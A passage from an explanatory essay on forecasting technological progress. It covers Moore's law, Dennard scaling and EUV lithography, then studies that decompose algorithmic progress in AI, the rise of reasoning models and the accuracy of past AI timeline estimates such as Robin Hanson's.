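He predicted the new rate correctly, but the slowdown came almost immediately, earlier than he had expected, and chips had fewer components than he had forecast. He had counted on a very dense new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, which failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it. Mollick later plotted 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s and found that their density had doubled about every 26 months.

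Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each of which replaced the last when the industry changed. The early record would also have looked much less regular if Moore's 1975 graph had included all the chips on sale. He plotted only those close to the greatest complexity that factories could achieve, and he could find none from 1965 to 1968.

### Why smaller transistors were also better

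Robert Dennard's group at IBM explained why engineers could keep packing more transistors together without overheating the chip, which Moore's graphs did not. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave rules for shrinking the kind of transistor that most chips now use. In this device, a voltage on an electrode called the gate controls whether current flows through a channel in the silicon beneath it. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel.

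The rules, now known as Dennard scaling, are unrelated to the scaling of AI models. Engineers divide every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, k, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. This leaves the electric field inside the transistor unchanged. The other effects follow:

- **Current (I)** falls to 1/k. The thinner insulator strengthens the gate's effect by k, but the lower voltages reduce the current by k².
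- **Capacitance (C)**, the charge needed for each volt, depends on area divided by insulator thickness. It changes by (1/k²)/(1/k), which is 1/k.
- **Switching delay** is proportional to VC/I, where V is the voltage. It changes by (1/k)(1/k)/(1/k), which is also 1/k, so the transistor is k times as fast.
- **Power** is VI, which falls to 1/k².
- **Area** falls to 1/k² too, so power per unit of area stays the same.

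With a scaling factor of k = 5, a chip of the same size can hold 25 times as many transistors, each five times as fast, and produce no more heat. Dennard's group made transistors scaled by this factor and found that their currents and threshold voltages (the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on) closely matched the predictions.

Popper wanted a trend explained before anyone relied on it, and Dennard's rules come close to explaining this one. They give the conditions under which shrinking transistors continues to bring benefits. Engineers could therefore check whether those conditions would still hold, and the 1974 paper had already identified one that would not.

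### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor never switches off completely. Below the threshold voltage, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. When engineers lower the threshold along with the other voltages, more current therefore leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Dennard's group warned in 1974 that this behaviour "does not scale as desired".

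For decades, leakage current was too small to matter much. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reported that leakage had become a significant part of the total power in fast chips. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold voltage by a tenth of a volt multiplied the leakage by about ten. Cutting the voltages any further would have increased the total power needed for the same performance. The gate insulator had also become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it.

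If engineers shrink transistors' dimensions by a factor of k at a fixed voltage and run them k times as fast, each one uses the same power in 1/k² of the area, so power per unit of area rises by a factor of k². After two generations of chips, each with dimensions about 0.7 times those of the last, chips would produce four times as much heat per square centimetre. To avoid this, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds at around 3 billion cycles per second (3 gigahertz).

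Experts foresaw the limit surprisingly well. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* cites a 1995 paper in which Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi expected leakage to remain fairly unproblematic up to 2004. The comment adds that it was much less certain whether anyone would find ways around the problem.

Dennard and his co-authors calculated in 2006 that, with a modest cut in voltage, a chip two generations later could run four times as many processors on the same total power, each about 32 per cent faster. Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Graphics processors take this further, with thousands of simple units working at once. Many programs gain little from this because each step depends on the one before, but training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy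 to divide among many units. The end of Dennard scaling pushed the industry towards chips that happened to suit deep learning.

Designers of AI chips also saved power by using less precise numbers. A circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so halving the number of digits cuts its size to about a quarter. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, and designers have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and sometimes 4.

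Other engineers reduced the leakage itself. In 2007 Intel introduced a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. From 2011 it raised the channel into a fin with the gate on three sides, and in the newest transistors the gate surrounds the channel. Manufacturers also use advanced packaging, which joins several chips and stacks of memory so closely that they work almost as one.

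### Targets that nobody knew how to meet

American chip makers began publishing shared roadmaps in the early 1990s, and industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined them in 1998. The resulting International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) listed the requirements for each future generation of chips, such as line width, insulator thickness and alignment accuracy, and the year the industry would need to meet them. The colour of each entry showed how ready the technology was. Semiconductor Digest explains that white meant solutions existed, yellow meant companies were pursuing them, and red meant there were "no known solutions".

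ITRS, in what appears to be its 2001 edition, placed most of the red entries within five years. Engineers called these entries the red brick wall. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gave two definitions of a red brick, a requirement with no known solution and something that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

The second definition explains why an industry would publish targets it did not know how to meet. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software at the same time, usually from different companies. None of these suppliers wants to spend heavily on a tool that will be ready years before or after the others. A common date reduces that risk. The targets also show researchers which problems the industry will pay them to solve.

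But a date on a roadmap did not guarantee a solution. According to Kahng's slides, the 2001 edition projected that processor clock speeds would double about every three years until 2010. The fastest personal computers of 2001 ran at 2 gigahertz, so that rate would have brought them to about 16 gigahertz by 2010. Even now, ordinary processors run at roughly 3 to 6 gigahertz. People remember Moore's law as a forecast that kept coming true partly because it describes the number of transistors, which kept growing after clock speeds stalled.

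### An invention on a schedule

In lithography, factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, or reflecting it off one, onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. In the mid-1970s both Moore and Dennard's group looked to electron beams or X-rays for the finest patterns. Mollick notes that the industry later expected ordinary photolithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and that some firms developed expensive replacements. But engineers kept improving photolithography, eventually using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

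Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close enough to X-rays that early researchers called the method soft X-ray projection lithography. Hiroo Kinoshita worked on it at the Japanese telephone company NTT despite scepticism from other researchers, and Bell Labs published a proposal in 1991, according to *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*. In 1997 a group of chip makers led by Intel formed a company, EUV LLC, which paid three American national laboratories to develop the technology. Gwyn and Wurm (2008) recall in *EUV LLC* that the programme was meant to last three years but ran for six. According to *Making EUV*, by the Dutch company ASML, ASML began its own programme in 1997 and started working with the Americans two years later.

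Supporters hoped EUV would reach factories around the mid-2000s. The first commercial electronics made with it arrived in 2019, according to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

Engineers understood how an EUV machine should work but found it very hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror loses about 30 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten reflections. To produce the light, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a hot, glowing gas. For years this gave too little light to print wafers at a profitable speed. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* reports that ASML spent billions on the problem and received large sums from Intel and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

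Before EUV arrived, chip makers kept shrinking transistors by other routes. They filled the gap between lens and wafer with water, which shortens the light's effective wavelength, and they printed fine patterns in several passes. Repeated printing was slow and costly, and it was becoming impractical when EUV arrived. VerWey writes that people hailed EUV as "the machine that saved Moore's Law". The episode illustrates Gwern's argument that a project fails only if every route fails. A forecaster in the late 1990s who extended the trend in transistor size would have done better than one who tried to predict when EUV would arrive.

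### A property of the technology or a shared target

Moore's law may have been regular because transistors were easy to improve at a steady rate, or because companies aimed for that rate and spent whatever was needed to reach it. The cause matters for forecasting, since a trend that comes from the technology should continue until it meets a physical limit, while one that comes from a target could end as soon as companies lose interest or run out of money.

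Mollick's account of the 64K memory chip, which stored about 64,000 bits, is the best evidence that the expected pace of miniaturisation acted as a target. Most American manufacturers tried to introduce advanced techniques in that generation and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world sales of this type of memory, known as DRAM. Mollick argues that before foreign competition, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation and pushed the industry off its expected pace. Once there was competition, that pace became the safest to follow, because a company that fell behind lost its market and one that tried to get too far ahead risked the same fate.

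However, the trend began before the industry set targets for it. The number of components on a chip grew 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975, and Moore told Mollick he did not think anybody was planning a business around his forecast even in 1975. If targets were enough to keep progress on schedule, it is also hard to explain why chip makers missed their clock speed targets. The companies had the same roadmap and an equally strong commercial reason to meet it, but current leakage prevented them.

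The two explanations complement each other. Physics allowed engineers to make transistors much smaller, and until the mid-2000s this made chips faster without using more power per unit of area. Competition and shared plans turned an irregular series of inventions into a fairly regular one and kept it going after the physical benefits shrank, though this took more and more research. Forecasters who extend trends in AI compute rely on a similar combination. Their forecasts can fail if a method stops working or if the companies paying for the compute decide to slow down, as Amodei has urged them to do.

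### Chips in 2025 and 2026

TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025, and Intel began making processors with its 18A process the same year. Both use transistors whose gates surround the channel. The names no longer describe any dimension of the transistors, which are still tens of nanometres across. TSMC claims that the new generation packs in about 15 per cent more transistors than the last and uses 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. The previous generation was about two years old, so Moore's 1975 rate would have required 100 per cent more.

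AI chips have improved much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that, at a fixed numerical precision, leading AI chips get about 43 per cent faster each year, become about 40 per cent more energy efficient, and do about 30 per cent more calculation per dollar. Their speed therefore doubles in just under two years, about the rate Moore forecast in 1975 for the number of components on a chip. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of that growth, measured in doublings. The rest comes mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

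In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a decade of progress in the company's AI chips much as Moore had done in 1975. He attributed a thousandfold gain in speed to four factors: 16 from shorter numbers, 12.5 from instructions that do more work at once, 2 from skipping zeros, and only 2.5 from better manufacturing. By this account, most of the gain again came from clever design, and some of those design gains will again run out, because designers have already shortened numbers from 32 bits to 4 and can halve them only twice more before reaching a single bit.

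Physics also sets a minimum for the energy used. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9×10^-21 joules. A recent Nvidia chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs about 2.2×10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers uses around 4.5×10^-13 joules for each operation, or roughly 160 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

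That ratio greatly exaggerates the room for improvement. A single operation erases many bits, transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and the chip also uses energy to move data along wires. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took these factors into account in 2023 and estimated that chips of the present type could become about 200 times more efficient. At 40 per cent a year, that would take around 16 years, until about 2039. Their estimate is rough, but it suggests that limits on energy efficiency will not stop the growth in AI compute before most of the dates in the AI Futures forecasts. Continuing the efficiency trend into the 2040s would probably require a different kind of computer.

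### Whether electronics is an exception

Forecasters who use Moore's law as their model may be generalising from an unusual case. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay compared the institute's expectations with what had happened. The institute was right about fast data processing, fax machines and electronic banking, but personal flying platforms, artificial moons and undersea colonies had not appeared. Kay concluded that one extraordinary sector, electronics, had led people to exaggerate how fast everything else was changing.

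Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, tested the list more formally. He asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of all the forecasts were accurate by this measure. The figure was about 80 per cent in computers and communication, and no higher than about 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads as extreme overconfidence.

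The futurist Andy Hines later scored the same list and judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close. His result supports the overall figure, but the 80 per cent for computing is less secure. If the nine fields were about equal in size, each had around 11 forecasts, and a different verdict on one forecast would change a field's score by nine percentage points. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives some support to the gap between fields, as it describes a separate review of 310 forecasts in which those about computers and autonomous systems did better than those about other technologies. The low scores in the other fields are normal, since Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of American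 predictions from that period had come true or were on the way to doing so.

Albright argues that forecasters could see where the costs of computing and communication were heading because those costs were already falling steadily in 1967. But Kay noticed that the forecasters had not anticipated miniaturisation, the trend that would make computing cheap. They predicted what computing would be used for, but expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer instead of having computers of their own.

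Some of their success probably came from the kind of forecast they made. The experts gave one of their best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers", which required cheaper versions of machines that companies already owned, and two of their worst to human hibernation, which required biological knowledge that nobody had. Drexler's distinction between engineering and science explains those results about as well as a falling cost curve does. It does not explain why another forecast near the bottom of the list, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, failed. Engineers already knew how to make the explosions, but few people were willing to accept the consequences.

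## Whether AI methods improved by a few leaps or many small steps

In 1975, Moore divided the growth of the microchip into factors and found that clever design was the largest. Researchers have recently tried to break down the progress of AI methods in a similar way, and the argument that breakthroughs arrive at a regular rate depends on the result. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes, but newer experiments suggest that most of the measured gain may have come from one invention.

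### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers use compute-equivalent gain to compare very different methods on one scale. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. Most studies treat f as fixed for each method, but a method may help a large model more than a small one. Much of the disagreement about AI progress comes from this.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Many forecasters have used this estimate. The researchers analysed the scores of about 231 language models on two standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law, assumed that better methods made each parameter and each token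 of data more effective at a constant yearly rate, and fitted that rate to the scores.

Continuing that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, and they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Over the same period, developers increased the actual compute used in training runs about a million-fold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a possible flaw in the calculation, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Some have better methods than others, and a developer chooses how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work. If companies with excellent methods often lead the field without huge datasets, the calculation will understate how much data helps and attribute too much of the progress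 to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

Whitfill found a hint that the estimate is too high. The formula gets the rate of progress by dividing a yearly improvement by b, the exponent that describes how strongly extra data reduces error. Experiments that held the method fixed gave a b of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical data. If the experimental value is right, they overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold over the same years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of b could differ for many other reasons.

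### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem, because the researcher decides which method to use with how much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for older versions, one at a time. They then measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. The modern components brought these gains:

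- **Normalisation**, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, brought 1.87-fold, mostly because designers moved it to a better place in the network.
- **The optimiser**, the rule that decides how to change each parameter during training, brought 1.67-fold.
- **Positional encoding**, which tells the network what order the tokens come in, brought 1.44-fold.
- **The activation function**, a calculation that the network applies between its layers, brought 1.17-fold.
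- **The learning-rate schedule**, which sets how the size of the parameter changes varies during training, made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

Even these gains overlap. Multiplying the individual gains by the gain from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer predicts a 21.7-fold total, but the team found only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a small modern Transformer directly with an LSTM. They offer the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than a real Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

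The team took estimates for three other innovations from earlier studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including them raises the total to about 76-fold, which is more than Whitfill's rough correction would allow but still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

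### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain in larger models. An LSTM has no need of attention, because it reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted the same formula to each:

error above the minimum = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and the minimum is the error that no amount of scaling removes. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19 per cent of the Transformer's error above that minimum and 14 per cent of the LSTM's, so the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute a little more than doubles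 the Transformer's advantage. The team estimated that this advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and, for an early Transformer design, 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

They found one other change that mattered more at large scales. In 2020 Kaplan's group had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's group found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Kaplan's group had studied small models, for which the mistake made little difference, but it mattered more as models grew. By 2023 the correction improved efficiency about 3.7-fold, assuming that developers had been following the earlier advice, though nobody knows whether many of them had.

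With a factor of 2.6 for innovations that help small and large models equally, the total comes to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out on a log scale, for example by counting how many times each one doubles efficiency:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
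| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The Transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88 per cent. Without the Transformer's factor, the total would be less than tenfold.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they adjusted the curves a different way, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The Transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the progress each time, so the 88 per cent share is more certain than the 3,360-fold total. Both could be wrong if LSTMs scale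 better than the experiments suggest. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

If developers stopped inventing methods but kept training larger versions of the same Transformer, with compute growing about fourfold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year measured against an LSTM, but it would not rise at all measured against a standard Transformer. The rise against the LSTM would look like a steady stream of discoveries, although it would come from one discovery, the Transformer, and steadily growing compute.

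This partly supports both sides. Forecasters who extended the efficiency trend after 2017 could have been right without anyone making another large discovery. But the trend would have depended on an invention that nobody could have described in 2012 and whose importance was hard to see even in 2017. A researcher who compares methods only on small models can easily miss one that becomes valuable later. By contrast, the rebalancing corrected a measurement, and anyone with enough compute could have found it by repeating Kaplan's experiments at a larger scale.

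The Transformer does not quite fit the strict definition of a breakthrough, because LSTMs might have reached the same performance eventually. If compute grows fourfold a year, their 352-fold disadvantage amounts to about four years of growth. However, the delay would have grown as developers aimed higher, and because developers cannot keep multiplying their spending for long, an inefficient method can make a goal unaffordable.

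If this account is right, some forecasts count the same gain twice. The usual estimate that effective compute grows up to 15-fold a year includes a threefold gain in efficiency. If most of the efficiency gain exists only in comparison with LSTMs, a forecaster who starts from today's Transformers should leave it out. If only compute grew, at about 4.5-fold a year, getting from 5×10^26 to 10^30 FLOP would take about five years instead of 2.8. Efficiency would also largely stop improving if companies stopped paying for larger runs, whereas many forecasters assume it would keep improving at the same rate.

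### The evidence for many small steps

Ho and colleagues came to a very different conclusion about the Transformer. They estimated its gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that is about 20 per cent of the total gain they estimated, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also found no clear slowdown after 2017, though one might have expected a slowdown if progress had depended mainly on one big idea.

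But their method could hardly have detected a Transformer advantage that grows with scale, because they assumed that a Transformer reduces the error by a fixed percentage (about 4.6 per cent) at any size. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. The lack of a slowdown is not strong evidence against a single large invention either, because compute grew quickly after 2017, and an advantage that grew with it would also have prevented a slowdown.

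Better data is a stronger reason to believe in many small steps. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so they could not measure what better data contributes. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho himself argues that data improvements probably account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on poorly filtered web pages, but now they select and clean the text and use other models to write more of it. A small model can also learn from a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute.

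This kind of work involves many separate improvements, and it could explain gains that scaling cannot. Ho notes that models improved in the past year although training compute did not grow much. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled by October 2026, which is also hard to attribute to the Transformer's widening advantage, since compute had not grown any faster than before. But Ho does not think either explanation fully accounts for the numbers, and concludes that better data and a few scale-dependent inventions probably both mattered.

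The newer estimates of the overall rate are mostly higher and no more precise. In the same post, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating to his own 2024 estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research group MIRI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. Some developers may reach that level by distilling a larger model, which does not help anyone build the first model to reach it.

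Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply required compute halves every six to eight months. Two are about the compute needed to train a model and the third is about the compute needed to run one, and the post argues that they describe three entirely different processes.

### Reasoning models

None of these experiments covers the largest change in method since 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning after pre-training:

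1. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its working.
3. The program marks the final answers.
4. Training changes the parameters so that the kinds of working that led to correct answers become more likely.

Longer working also gives the model more computation for a hard question, because a Transformer does only a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. A company can therefore improve answers by using more compute either when training the model or when running it, but the extra compute for running it adds to the cost of every answer.

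Several people had described the ingredients beforehand. Patel's Believer said in 2023 that models would learn from their own correct attempts at checkable problems, and Aschenbrenner expected gains from step-by-step reasoning. In their March 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues excluded search methods and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to write out its working. They noted that such techniques could significantly improve an already trained model.

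But nobody could be sure that reasoning training would work until models were good enough to try it on. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and a model as weak as GPT-2 would have produced very few on hard problems. In the Epoch AI post, Ho writes that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time at that size. He also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A forecaster in 2023 could have listed reasoning training among the promising ideas, but would have struggled to distinguish it from those that later failed.

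On the strict definition, reasoning models were probably not a breakthrough, because people had specified the main idea in advance. It is less clear whether developers could have done without it. An economist would ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect. Ho and Arden Berg, whom the Epoch post cites, estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to roughly ten times more compute. At fourfold growth a year, that is a little over a year and a half of scaling. Chollet, though, thought no amount of scaling would have brought GPT-4 to o3's score on his ARC-AGI puzzles. The delay without reasoning training might therefore have been short for some abilities and very long for others.

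### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI capability, rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The index's scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. In its newsletter, Epoch AI reports that the rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

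The timing only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, since the estimated change came five months before o1-preview. The best score rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 132.3 in May, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, took the lead. That rise may be partly noise, because Gemini's score could plausibly have been from 125 to 134. A larger rise followed, to 136.4 with o1-mini in September and 142.3 with the full o1 in December. GPT-4.5, a conventional model that OpenAI released two months later, scored only 137.2.

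Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the connection more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and conventional models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a later update, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for conventional ones.

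Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the speedup, because developers also began using much more compute at run time in the same few months. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of OpenAI's gains came without better pre-training. The speedup may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that showed it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speedup, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

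Extending the old trend of 8 points a year from April 2024 gives an expected best score of about 140 in November 2025. The actual best score was 154, about 21 months ahead of that forecast. Progress sped up here, as it often did after the jumps that Grace studied, whereas Scott Alexander expects it to continue at its old rate after a change of paradigm. The comparison is imperfect, because Alexander was predicting what would happen if LLMs stalled and something else replaced them, but developers added reasoning training to LLMs that were still improving.

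## Whether an early stage means slow progress

Epoch AI could measure the recent speedup because it had years of earlier test scores for comparison. Forecasters usually have much less data about a young technology, and many instead say that it will take a long time because it is in its infancy. People have said this about AI, copying brains into software, and quantum computers, which can so far factor only very small numbers.

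An early stage doesn't imply a long wait without an assumption about pace, because a technology that is far from its goal may be approaching it quickly. Nor is a long wait likely just because work on a technology has recently begun. The T/(T + t) rule behind Scott Alexander's estimates predicts a short wait when little time has passed.

### A constant pace

Robin Hanson, who thought Drexler's nanotechnology was centuries away, made a similar estimate for AI. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference in his old specialty, probabilistic reasoning. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates human-level AI was probably at least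 a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson went on asking experts until 2017, and their answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell put progress in analogical reasoning at 5 per cent, and Claire Cardie put progress in language processing at 20 per cent. Aaron Dollar said robotic grasping had come less than 1 per cent of the way, though he had noticed progress speeding up. Two people told Hanson that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in timetabling) had reached human level 20 years earlier. He asked about each field as people had defined it two decades before, so that nobody could redefine it to focus on the parts that had gone well.

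If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance to its goal in T years, it needs another T(1 − f)/f years at a constant pace. If its total progress doubles every d years instead, the time left is d × log₂(1/f).

| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if progress doubles every 5 years | Years left if progress doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 33 | 13 |
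| 5% | 380 | 22 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 180 | 17 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 80 | 12 | 4.6 |

Whether the true share is 5 or 10 per cent matters a great deal if progress is constant, but if progress doubles steadily, the difference is only one doubling. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends less on his percentages than on his experts' impression that progress was not accelerating. That impression is some evidence, because if a field's total progress doubled every two years, half of it would have come in the last two years, and people working in the field would probably have noticed.

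AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the constant-pace formula to the answers Hanson collected and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Hanson's data implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for human-level AI, and the larger survey implied 36. Experience explains part of the gap, because Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight respondents with that much experience implied 142 years, while answers from the 69 with less than ten years implied 24.

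Accelerating progress would produce this pattern. Suppose a field is 20 per cent of the way to its goal and its total progress doubles every five years, so it will reach the goal in about 12 years. A researcher who joined five years ago has seen the field cover 11 per cent of the distance that remained then, which implies a wait of 40 years under the constant-pace formula. A researcher who joined 20 years ago has seen it cover 19 per cent, which implies a wait of 85 years. Both estimates are much too pessimistic, especially the second. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. But AI Impacts points out that newcomers may instead be overrating the progress they have seen.

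Hanson's estimate has held up poorly for language and reasoning. At a constant pace, analogical reasoning would have gone from 5 per cent of the distance to human ability in 2012 to about 8.5 per cent in 2026. The ARC-AGI puzzles test something close to analogical reasoning, and by July 2026 the best verified score on their second version was 92.5 per cent. That score is hard to reconcile with 8.5 per cent, even though it doesn't measure distance to human ability. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences, and human judges rated 26.7 per cent of the sentences true. Commercial models now describe videos routinely. The low figure for grasping has held up better, since robots still handle unfamiliar objects far less reliably than people do.

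Hanson did not change his mind as language models arrived. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he still thought AI was at least a century away. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3 appeared, he gave a median date of about 2150 and offered to bet that it would not come within 30 years. He had left physics for AI in the 1980s because of dramatic demonstrations, and had learned that equally dramatic ones appear every decade. He preferred to watch how much the world pays for AI compared with human labour, a share that he said had always been tiny and was rising very slowly. The share is still tiny, but it is no longer rising slowly, because the leading AI companies' revenue is growing several-fold each year.

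His caution was a reasonable response to decades of false alarms, but recently caution has led to larger errors than optimism. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

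Judgements about a technology's maturity can also change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later he tried newer agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### The human genome

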